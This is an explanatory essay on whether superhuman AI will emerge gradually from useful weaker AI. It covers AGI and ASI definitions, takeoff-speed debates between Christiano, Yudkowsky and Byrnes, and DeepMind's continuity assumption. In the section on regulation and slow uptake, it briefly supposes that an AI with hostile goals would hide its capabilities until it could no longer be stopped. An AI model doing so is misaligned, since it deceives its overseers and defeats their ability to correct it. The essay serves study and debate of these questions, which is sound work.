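# Will superhuman AI grow out of weaker AI, and what does that mean for humanlike AI?

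## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best people, either in one field (narrow) or in nearly all cognitive work (general). Narrow examples have existed for years, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Nobody has built a general one. Most people who forecast it expect developers to get there from weaker AI by adding computing power, data and better methods, with each version useful enough to sell. A minority expects a jump to a system far more capable than any before it, with earlier systems of the same kind having been of little use.

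Whether superhuman AI grows out of useful weaker AI also affects how a firm will judge a humanlike or superhuman system, because the firm will compare it with whatever it would use otherwise. If superhuman AI does develop this way, the firm is probably already running last year's model, and the new system can look like a modest upgrade. If superhuman AI arrives suddenly, the alternative is a human employee, and the same system can look revolutionary.

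### AGI, ASI and the human yardstick

The definitions here come from *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In the paper's example, an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

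That is a very high standard, and even very capable systems can fall short of it. A system as good as a human expert in every field, but no better, falls somewhere between AGI and ASI, and Genewein and colleagues don't name that level. The 2010 date fixes the comparison, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, humans could in the extreme case match any ASI by building one first and giving it the problem.

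Underneath the informal definitions lies a formal one, the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate, V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Simple environments therefore count for more. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as grounding. The score treats intelligence as a continuum, with AGI and ASI as regions on it. AI could still advance along that continuum in jumps, just as temperature can jump on a thermometer's continuous scale.

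Real systems also have uneven abilities. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports results from a framework that scores AI on ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and newer models have since overtaken both. The ability profile is strong in mathematics and general knowledge but poor in long-term memory storage. Since current models already beat people at many things, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start.

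*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight rival definitions of AGI, from AI that can do "most economically valuable work" to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report, from the research organisation RAND, discloses that language models drafted most of its text. The choice of definition matters a great deal for forecasts, even between targets that sound nearly the same to a lay reader. In a 2023 survey the report cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

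Researchers also disagree about the word "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a scheme by Morris and colleagues, in which a system is either narrow or general, with one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that has five grades. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a theoretical definition because humans differ too much in ability, schooling and access to tools, and because nobody has fixed which tasks count or how to add them up. This objection seems right about theory, but it matters less for the practical question, because an employer usually knows which employee the machine would replace.

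### Three senses of "humanlike"

People call an AI humanlike when it resembles a person in its range of abilities, in how it works inside, or in the role it fills. An AI can easily resemble a person in one of these ways but not the others.

An AI can be humanlike in its role, its workings or its range of abilities without being humanlike in the other two. A telephone system that books restaurant tables fills a role that a person used to fill, but it can do nothing else and nothing inside it resembles a brain. A detailed computer model of a small patch of human cortex, which a laboratory runs to study epilepsy, has humanlike workings but no job and no general abilities. An AGI that ran as thousands of copies inside a logistics network, with no copy holding anything like a person's job, would be an example of range alone.

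Even AI systems that talk like people work very differently from people. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can pause a digital system, move it to faster hardware, copy it exactly, including its memories, and pass what one copy has learned to the others. None of this is possible with a human employee. It would be possible with a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would, even though its workings are humanlike. The term "humanlike AI" is therefore rather unclear on its own, and writers need to state which sense they mean each time.

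### Descent, continuity and prior use

The claim that superhuman AI will "come from" weaker AI combines three separate claims. Descent means developers build the strong system out of weaker ones. Continuity means no large jump separates the strong system from its predecessors. Prior use means people widely use the weaker systems first.

Suppose a laboratory trains ten models in a row, building each one from the code and data of the last, and scores them on a broad test where the median person gets 50. The first nine scores rise gradually from 10 to 18, and the tenth is 90. Descent holds in this case, but continuity fails because the scores jump from well below the human median to well above it in one step.

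Now suppose instead that the scores climb steadily from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, but the laboratory releases only the tenth model. Descent and continuity both hold, but there was no prior use. Customers would encounter a superhuman system without having seen the steady progress that the engineers saw. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between the date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, the date it enters widely used products, and the date it measurably affects society.

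Even without secrecy, AI could improve gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until it was about to transform it, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI's output starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every six months, while everything else stands still. It reaches 6.4% of the original economy after three years and about 26% after four, and overtakes the rest after five. AI's output grows at the same rate throughout, but an economist would see little effect for most of that time.

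There can also be prior use without descent. A working brain emulation might appear when chatbots are already widespread, without having drawn on them at all. Buyers would still compare it with the chatbots. What humanlike AI competes against therefore depends mainly on whether weaker AI is in use, and much less on whether that AI is an ancestor.

### What "takeoff" can mean

In the literature, "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. The LessWrong forum's entry *AI Takeoff* describes a "soft" takeoff as lasting years or decades. Others prefer something easier to measure. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, Tom Davidson examines how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

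The most useful sorting of the vocabulary comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considers the escalation from some level of AI capability, A, to a much higher and riskier level, B, and separates five things that it might be:

- Fast: the escalation takes little time.
- Discontinuous: it goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
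- Concentrated: it leaves one actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else has.
- An intelligence explosion: AI helps to improve AI, and the feedback produces explosive growth for at least a while.
- Recursive self-improvement: one particular system improves itself, then uses the improved abilities to do it again.

An escalation can be fast without fitting any of the other terms. If capabilities had been doubling every few months for years, another year at that rate would bring startling change without breaking the trend, and several companies could stay level with each other throughout. Feedback doesn't guarantee an explosion, since each round of improvement may yield less than the one before. Carlsmith uses "discontinuous" to mean not continuous in the sense defined above. Whether a change is discontinuous therefore depends on the trend it is compared with, and people can disagree about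 which trend to use.

### How developers train a language model

Much of the later argument depends on the fact that today's leading systems learned from human text. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers feed it enormous amounts of text, cut into words and pieces of words. At every point the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. It does this by reducing a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that piece. For example, if "Paris" comes next after "The capital of France is", the penalty is 1.61 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. Over a vast number of these adjustments, the model learns grammar, facts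 and a good deal of the reasoning in the text, because they all help it predict the next piece.

In post-training, which comes next, developers show the model examples of good answers, adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer, and give it problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. This last method, reinforcement learning, makes the model less dependent on human text, because it can be rewarded for a solution that nobody has written down.

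How much this weakens the connection is unsettled. Genewein and colleagues think training on human data seems to give models a grasp of human concepts. But they also list as a possible obstacle to ASI the hypothesis that such models cannot form new concepts from raw data. If that is true, LLMs could be very useful without superhuman AI growing out of them.

### The dispute since 1965

The statistician I. J. Good began the discussion of this question with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses everything a clever person can do intellectually. Designing machines is one of those things, so such a machine could design better ones. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He also thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human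 thought, or both, but LLM developers have since made a lot of progress using a different approach.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or go "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 debate in person. The exchange also covered brain emulation, according to Dai and Crowley's summary, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and from many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

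The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide readership in 2014 with *Superintelligence*. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that he defined a superintelligence as a mind far better than people at everything that matters in practice, from creative work in science to dealing with others. The same paper criticizes writers for often using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. The criticism is fair, and this usage makes forecasts from different decades hard to compare.

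Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) set out the version of the gradual view that most people now argue about. He expected a continuous acceleration spread over many actors, because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody built AGI itself. He and Yudkowsky debated this directly in 2021, and neither conceded the main point.

The dispute revived in 2025. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that superhuman AI would arrive suddenly, through a new, more brainlike kind of algorithm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the opposite view, describing AI as a "normal technology" to which societies would have time to adapt. In 2008, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a widely used general-purpose AI to point to. By 2025 there was ChatGPT, which Sarma and colleagues note had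 100 million users within two months of its launch.

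## The case that superhuman AI grows out of useful weaker AI

Most people who expect superhuman AI to grow out of useful weaker AI rely on some version of the argument in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI more easily than they can build the powerful AI itself.
2. Many groups are trying, and each can make money from whatever it gets working.
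3. A slightly worse version is nearly as valuable as the real thing.
4. Therefore somebody builds and sells the slightly worse version first.

By the same reasoning, if a system just short of superhuman comes first, a slightly worse one comes before it, and so on down to the products on sale today. Each new AI then replaces one that was nearly as good and already earning money. The argument fails if, at even one level of ability, the slightly worse system is worth far less than the one above it, because then nobody has much reason to sell it and buyers see a jump in ability.

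Nobody in the debate really denies the first premise. Yudkowsky objects that it can be true in ways that don't help the argument. In his line-by-line comments in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction did have a slightly worse predecessor, which was the same pile of material an hour earlier. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none of them was a working aeroplane that was just slower.

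The second premise matters because jumps are more likely when few people are working on a problem. AlphaGo seems to be a counterexample to the gradual view, since it was far ahead of earlier Go programs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post that summarises the debate, Christiano answered that there had been too little interest in AI for anyone to fill in the intermediate steps. If AI attracted trillions of dollars, he would expect far fewer jumps like AlphaGo. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

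### How fast "slow" is

Christiano proposed a test that economists could check. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling as well. If output doubles in T years, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 per year, which gives the following rates:

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
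|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today's pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A "slow" takeoff is therefore still extremely fast. If output doubles over four years and then doubles again in the fifth, the world economy quadruples in five years, which would take fifty at today's pace. The first doubling could come from steady growth of 19% a year, or from growth of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in successive years, in which case the first year would look like an ordinary boom.

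Christiano's "slow" takeoff is moderate by the usual definitions, since he expected a gap of years between AI that could bring about 50% growth and AI that could bring about 100%. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes the definitions in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

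Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems would already be changing the world before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky thought this wording was misleading, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from today. The two claims are compatible, because the impact can come earlier relative to superintelligence and still come at a later date.

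World output is also a rather insensitive measure of AI's productivity. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and always consume the two in the same proportions. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same budget buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the budget buys about twice as much. The second AI is a thousand times as productive as the first, but output is only about 10% higher.

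### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind defend a related assumption for practical reasons in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They want to test safety methods on each generation of AI and fix whatever fails before the next one, which only works if the next generation isn't wildly more capable. They therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

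The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities can grow in calendar time. If AI took over most AI research, research effort could increase enormously within a month and capabilities could leap with it, and the assumption would still hold. This makes it easier to defend but less informative for a customer, to whom the leap would seem sudden.

Shah and colleagues accept some jumps, even relative to inputs, as long as they are small, rare and narrow. A model shouldn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. Surprises should be rare enough that developers can handle them at reasonable expense. A spike in a single ability is tolerable because the system's other abilities will probably limit how it can use that one.

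Their first argument is that progress tends to be steady when thousands of people try to improve the same thing, because the work splits into many subproblems. If progress needs all of them solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they are alternative ways to make progress, the total is a sum of many partly independent contributions, and it fluctuates less, in relative terms, than each contribution does. With 100 independent contributions of equal size, for example, it fluctuates a tenth as much. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first, which makes a huge single gain less likely later. The historical search that Shah and colleagues cite found some large jumps in other technologies, but they were rare.

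Results on broad AI tests mostly fit this view. Shah and colleagues cite Owen, who predicted aggregate scores to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. This is fairly weak support, since an error of 20 points could hide an important jump. They also cite much better evidence from Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power used to train it.

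Performance on individual tasks improves less smoothly. Sometimes models get larger without improving on a task, and then performance suddenly rises, which researchers call emergence. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring over 90%. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a test called Hindsight Neglect. Each jump involved at least roughly ten times as much training compute.

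The scoring method can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a correct answer is ten words long, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^10, which is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8 and 90% when p is 0.99. Shah and colleagues are careful not to rely too much on this argument, because people usually care whether the whole answer is right, and researchers may only find a measure that improves smoothly after they have seen the jump.

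The objection Shah and colleagues find most compelling is that many new abilities may appear at once when AI reaches some level of coherent reasoning. Something like this happened with chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because the technique only helps models above a certain size. They reply that this is just the size at which chain of thought overtakes direct answers. Average performance with chain of thought rises smoothly with scale. They add that large jumps are rare in other technologies, even though those have thresholds too.

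This is a good answer about chain of thought, but it is less convincing about a threshold that no system has reached yet, because the only argument left is that jumps are generally rare. Shah and colleagues also accept that a completely new paradigm could progress at a different rate, and that they would then have to reconsider their whole approach.

### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes that AI could take from AGI to ASI, possibly all at the same time. The routes differ in how likely they are to produce useful weaker AI before ASI.

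**Scaling** is the route that best fits the gradual view. Developers train larger models on more data with more computing power, so each model is similar to the next but smaller. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective" computing power.

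Developers can't multiply their spending by 2.5 every year for long unless they have income or investors who expect it. Shah and colleagues think the willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training will depend largely on the results from intermediate models. On this route, the income and investment that weaker systems bring in fund the stronger ones.

The weaker systems also get cheaper after they are built. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They say AI can already translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and find and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

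In a 1959 passage that Shah and colleagues quote, I. J. Good guessed that no mechanical brain would be "really useful" until it was near a critical size, so the transition to exceedingly good machines would be very short. Good could still be right if superhuman AI is very close, but each further year of useful, less-than-human AI makes his guess harder to defend.

Genewein and colleagues divide possible new paradigms into changes that build on the current approach and changes that replace it. Developers can add the first kind, such as the ability to keep learning after training, to products people already use. The second kind, such as an entirely new architecture or training procedure, is much harder to predict.

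If a new paradigm leads to superhuman AI, the weaker AI already in wide use by then may be of a different kind, and early versions of the new kind may be useless. In a small example from computer vision, Shah and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, beat older networks at recognising images only when the training set was much larger than the million images in the standard collection. Until then, customers had no reason to choose them. Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival depends on the possibility that early versions of a new kind of AI will be useless.

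**Collectives of agents.** Superintelligence might also consist of many AGIs working together, as people do in firms and markets. Useful weaker systems would almost certainly come first, because each AGI would be useful by itself. Small teams would presumably also come before large ones.

The useful intermediate stage could be short, however, because an owner with enough computing power can go from ten agents to ten thousand far faster than a company can hire people. Genewein and colleagues also point out that emergence in systems of many agents is poorly understood, so a large team might have abilities that small teams showed no sign of. Today's teams may not be much of a guide to larger ones, because they often gain by doing work in parallel and have little real specialisation.

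In recursive improvement, AI contributes to better AI. It can do this by writing code and designing chips, by producing training data, or by dividing work among specialised agents so that the group can grow. Today's systems already speed up AI research somewhat, mostly through programming. This route therefore also produces useful weaker systems, but the laboratory that owns them may benefit most, and outsiders may never get to use the later ones. How long the intermediate stage lasts depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier, and on how long researchers have to wait for experiments and new chips.

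Christiano answered worries about recursive improvement by arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a tiny difference in input can completely change the result, as in a nuclear reactor. A burst of a million neutrons shrinks to about 45 after 10,000 generations if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows to about 22 billion if each produces 1.001.

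The comparison shows that smooth inputs don't guarantee smooth outputs, but it may not describe AI research well. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people and AI do the research together, and that better AI gradually reduces the human hours needed for each breakthrough. If so, going from almost no human work to none makes little difference. Yudkowsky's view requires partial automation to be worth little until automation is complete, but AI already helps programmers, which is evidence against this.

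### Smooth capability, uneven usefulness

The third premise, that a slightly worse AI is nearly as valuable, is the weakest. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano treats an AI with 95% of the technology as if it must have at least 10% of the impact. He argues that no cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also mentions AlphaFold, which only became good enough to start displacing other ways of determining the shapes of proteins with its second version.

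Language models are another example. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text, and this score has improved fairly steadily. In the discussion that Astral Codex Ten reports, the writer Gwern objected that the score doesn't show when a model becomes useful. On one such scale, where lower is better, a model at 0.95 might be a laughable toy and one at 0.90 largely useless, while one at 0.80 is useful. People could predict a future model's score without knowing what they could use the model for.

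The arithmetic of the ten-word answer also applies to work. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a mistake in any one ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only 8% of these jobs. At 99% per step it completes 61%, and at 99.9% it completes 95%. A firm that had no use for the first system might replace employees with the third.

But the first system is still useful for some jobs. It completes 77% of those that take five steps, and a person can check its work along the way on longer ones. An AI's value to the economy is the sum of its value across a huge number of jobs, each with its own threshold. If those thresholds are spread out, total value rises smoothly even though AI takes over each job suddenly, but total value jumps if most of the valuable jobs need the same missing ability and AI acquires it.

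The third premise therefore depends on how far apart the thresholds are. So far they seem well spread, because AI has become useful for programming, translation and many other tasks at different times. However, almost all work might still require certain abilities. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of current models, and most jobs that last for months need all three. An AI that suddenly became good at them could be worth much more than its predecessor, even if its other abilities changed little.

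Yudkowsky's favourite example of such a jump is the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain "technology" as people, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused. AI companies do select for usefulness and will make such changes as soon as they find them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies would wait so long to do it.

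Yudkowsky responds that human evolution reveals something about intelligence itself. He argues that a fairly small change to a brain adapted to a chimpanzee's life can produce abilities that extend to nuclear physics, and that AI researchers might find a similar change before their weaker systems have had much effect on the economy. Christiano's reply does show that the chimpanzee is a poor guide to what companies will do, but he still needs the evidence from technology and from AI itself to show that the path from weak AI to strong AI is smooth.

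### Regulation and slow uptake

Even if weaker AI is useful, governments and institutions may prevent people from using it. Yudkowsky has suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because selling the car requires government approval. Similarly, he argues that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves little time if approval still takes months.

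Concealment could have the same effect. A developer might avoid demonstrating an AI that would attract unwelcome attention. An AI with hostile goals might also do best to appear less capable than it is until it can no longer be stopped. In either case, the weaker systems would have little visible effect on the economy, even if the technology improved steadily.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano responded by asking for a way to measure AI's impact. He was willing to predict gradual change in spending on AI, the jobs it does and its benchmark scores, and he doubted that any important kind of impact would be impossible to measure. His reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because Yudkowsky had already explained why he expected jobs and revenue to lag behind the technology.

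A better reply is that regulators control some uses of AI far more tightly than others. A driverless car needs permission to go on the road, but programmers can use coding assistants without permission, and laboratories can use AI in their own research without it too. ChatGPT reached the public without having to pass anything like a drug trial.

The objection therefore weakens Christiano's growth test more than it weakens his claim that useful weaker AI will come first. World output could stay close to its trend because hospitals, builders and transport companies adopt AI slowly, even while millions of offices use it every day. If superhuman AI arrived under those conditions, takeoff might count as fast on Christiano's test even though useful weaker AI had come first.

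### What the gradual view predicts

Under the growth test, gradualists who name a year for the final acceleration commit themselves to a definite date for the slower doubling before it. If world output first doubles within a single year in 2031, for example, a four-year doubling must have begun by the start of 2027. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth instead stays at about 5% a year until the world abruptly ends. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology wouldn't expect either doubling. Astral Codex Ten reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's version a 69% chance after his debate with Yudkowsky, about four points less than before it.

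Ordinary growth in the meantime does little to settle the matter, because Christiano expects steady progress and Yudkowsky expects progress that looks steady until a sudden end. A four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky. Without one, Christiano's forecast fails only when a one-year doubling begins.

Other predictions are easier to test early. If Christiano is right about AlphaGo, surprising jumps should become rarer as more money and researchers go into AI. Each leading system should also have close substitutes, both among competitors' systems and among its developer's previous models. If a laboratory instead produced an AI that could do most office work when the best earlier system could do hardly any, Christiano would be wrong about the path. Shah and colleagues would be wrong too, unless the computing power, data and research behind the new system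 had increased just as dramatically.

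## The case that it arrives without useful predecessors

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect an AI system that can do most human work, though earlier systems of its kind could do hardly any. Yudkowsky argues mainly from human evolution. Byrnes says which algorithm he thinks is missing and why it would be nearly useless until it was almost finished, so his argument is easier to examine step by step.

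### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, who had a common ancestor only six or seven million years ago. A human brain is now about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but somebody who had tracked its gradual growth wouldn't have predicted the difference in abilities.

Some abilities also work only past a threshold. Suppose each generation of a species keeps 90% of what its parents knew, makes new discoveries worth 5% of its parents' total, and gains one more unit by luck. The species' knowledge levels off at 20 units. If it keeps 94%, its knowledge levels off at 100. If it keeps 96%, its knowledge never levels off, because each generation ends up with more than its parents had, even without the luck. A small improvement in memory or teaching can therefore determine whether a species stays with stone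 tools or eventually develops physics.

In this toy model, though, the threshold concerns how well a species passes on knowledge. If the human threshold was of that kind, AI may not have to cross it, since LLMs start with much of what people have written down. The timing of human history also only partly supports Yudkowsky. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has farmed for only the last 12,000 or so. This fits his claim that great ability can exist without much economic impact, but it is a poor model for a takeoff that lasts days or weeks.

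Christiano's reply that companies select for usefulness, while evolution didn't, is also limited, because companies can only select from what their researchers have thought of. However strongly they reward usefulness, they could still miss an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

### The algorithm in the cortex

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that AI still lacks a learning algorithm that every human brain runs. In his view, the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out more or less random and then learns vision, language, movement and reasoning. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. With a correct and complete theory, programmers could write a simulation that did everything a cortex does, but the simulations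 so far are too simple to do that.

Byrnes thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome. The genome's size partly supports this. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 for every bit. The genome can't list them all, so it has to specify a way of learning them. But it could still hold many separate tricks. One commenter on the post imagined twenty, each hard to discover and each making the AI somewhat smarter.

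Other commenters doubted that AI researchers have much left to learn from the cortex. One, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, thought that the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same thing, since both build a predictive model of the world. On that view, LLMs lack something like the deeper structures, and AGI will look like an LLM with additions. Another pointed out that several rival designs have matched the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. The cortex proves that some algorithm can do what people do, but neuroscientists disagree about how the cortex works, so nobody can say confidently how far that algorithm is from the ones in use.

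Byrnes's view of what the algorithm could do is more radical than most. He expects the new kind of AI to work things out along the way in every field, including fields that didn't exist when developers trained it. To get an AI to run a restaurant today, a company's engineers might collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. A person can open a restaurant without that preparation and learn as they go. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never be able to do this over long projects, however much developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for this in the post.

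One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that long-overlooked breakthroughs with huge profit potential are rare, though he offers wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also points to the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. Nobody can tell from the long delay whether the eventual proof will be complicated or short.

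### Why early versions would be useless

According to Byrnes, LLMs became useful early because they imitate people. A model trained to continue human text can produce a decent letter or a working program without having to invent letter-writing or programming. Imitation quickly gets it most of the way to human knowledge, but it is then unclear how to go further.

A brainlike system wouldn't have this shortcut. Byrnes agrees that people learn from each other, but he thinks they do it differently from LLMs. If Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she usually asks what he means, whereas an LLM in training becomes more likely to say the same thing in the same context. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, but an LLM trained on no language would never start producing it.

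Byrnes compares the new system to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Building a program that could climb from random moves to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work. Going from there to far beyond any human took little extra work, because the same process continued. He expects the same of a brainlike AI. Whatever might stop it from becoming superhuman would probably also stop it from doing useful intellectual work.

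LLMs make the useless stage longer. The new system won't attract many users or much money until it can do things that LLMs can't, and LLMs can already do a lot. A brainlike AI that could converse like a ten-year-old might have sold well if chatbots didn't exist, but as things are it would have few buyers, although it would surely interest scientists. This part of the argument is quite convincing even for someone who doubts the rest, because it depends only on the fact that a new product has to beat the existing ones.

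### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that once the new approach does anything that looks impressive, reaching ASI will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLM-based AI takes over AI research, the same progress takes millions of person-years, at least 30,000 times as many as Byrnes guesses.

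Part of his reason is that the human brain leaves plenty of room for improvement. Developers could add more neurons, run them faster, make the system more curious and less interested in status, and let copies share what they have learned. He also challenges gradualists to name the bottleneck that would slow progress between the first impressive version and ASI. It would have to be slow to fix without preventing the first version from being impressive, and he can't think of anything that qualifies. If researchers get stuck, they can search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for the brain's remaining tricks.

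He expects the passage to take two years at most. At the low end, a single training run might pass both "clearly relevant" and ASI within the same week. The resulting system wouldn't know everything. If its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, it would need to read for a day to understand the subject better than any human expert.

A fast takeoff doesn't require an AI that improves itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the rate of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. In the usual argument for a fast takeoff, resistance rises steeply, but effort rises even faster because AIs are doing the research. Byrnes expects a similar speed from ordinary human effort because he thinks resistance will be low. AI that is good at AI research would shorten the last part of the process, but he thinks the controversial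 part would be over by then.

### One graphics card and no customers

Byrnes guesses that a human-level system would need only about one gaming graphics card, both to run at human speed and to train from scratch. He also estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing power developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10^22.

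He expects researchers to use about ten H100s in practice, since training on a single gaming card might take many months. An H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Ten of them would finish the job in about 23 days at full speed, and renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $17,000. Tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford that.

If Byrnes is right about the cost of training, the developers would have little reason to sell early versions. LLM companies need revenue or investors to pay for the next, larger model, but a group that trains its models for the price of a used car doesn't. Its engineers would do better to spend a month on the obvious improvements than on preparing a product. The developers might also hold a system back because they were worried about its safety or welfare. Byrnes doubts they would even use it much themselves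 before it became superintelligent.

Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's, with better chips, better LLMs, and perhaps an early version of the new AI in robots. Byrnes rules out the visible upheaval that Christiano expects, in which the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

The system that arrives suddenly in this scenario is humanlike in its inner workings. It learns the way a cortex learns, and Byrnes thinks this would give it a much better claim to consciousness than LLMs have. Unlike a brain emulation, it wouldn't be a copy of a particular brain, and its abilities would soon exceed human ones. Byrnes compares it to a million telepathic, sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. LLMs write like people and do parts of people's jobs, but they work quite differently inside. Buyers who had never seen a weaker version of the brainlike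 system would still have LLMs to compare it with.

### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that an incomplete version of the new algorithm will come first, and that although it will be inefficient, somebody can run it on a much larger cluster of chips. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

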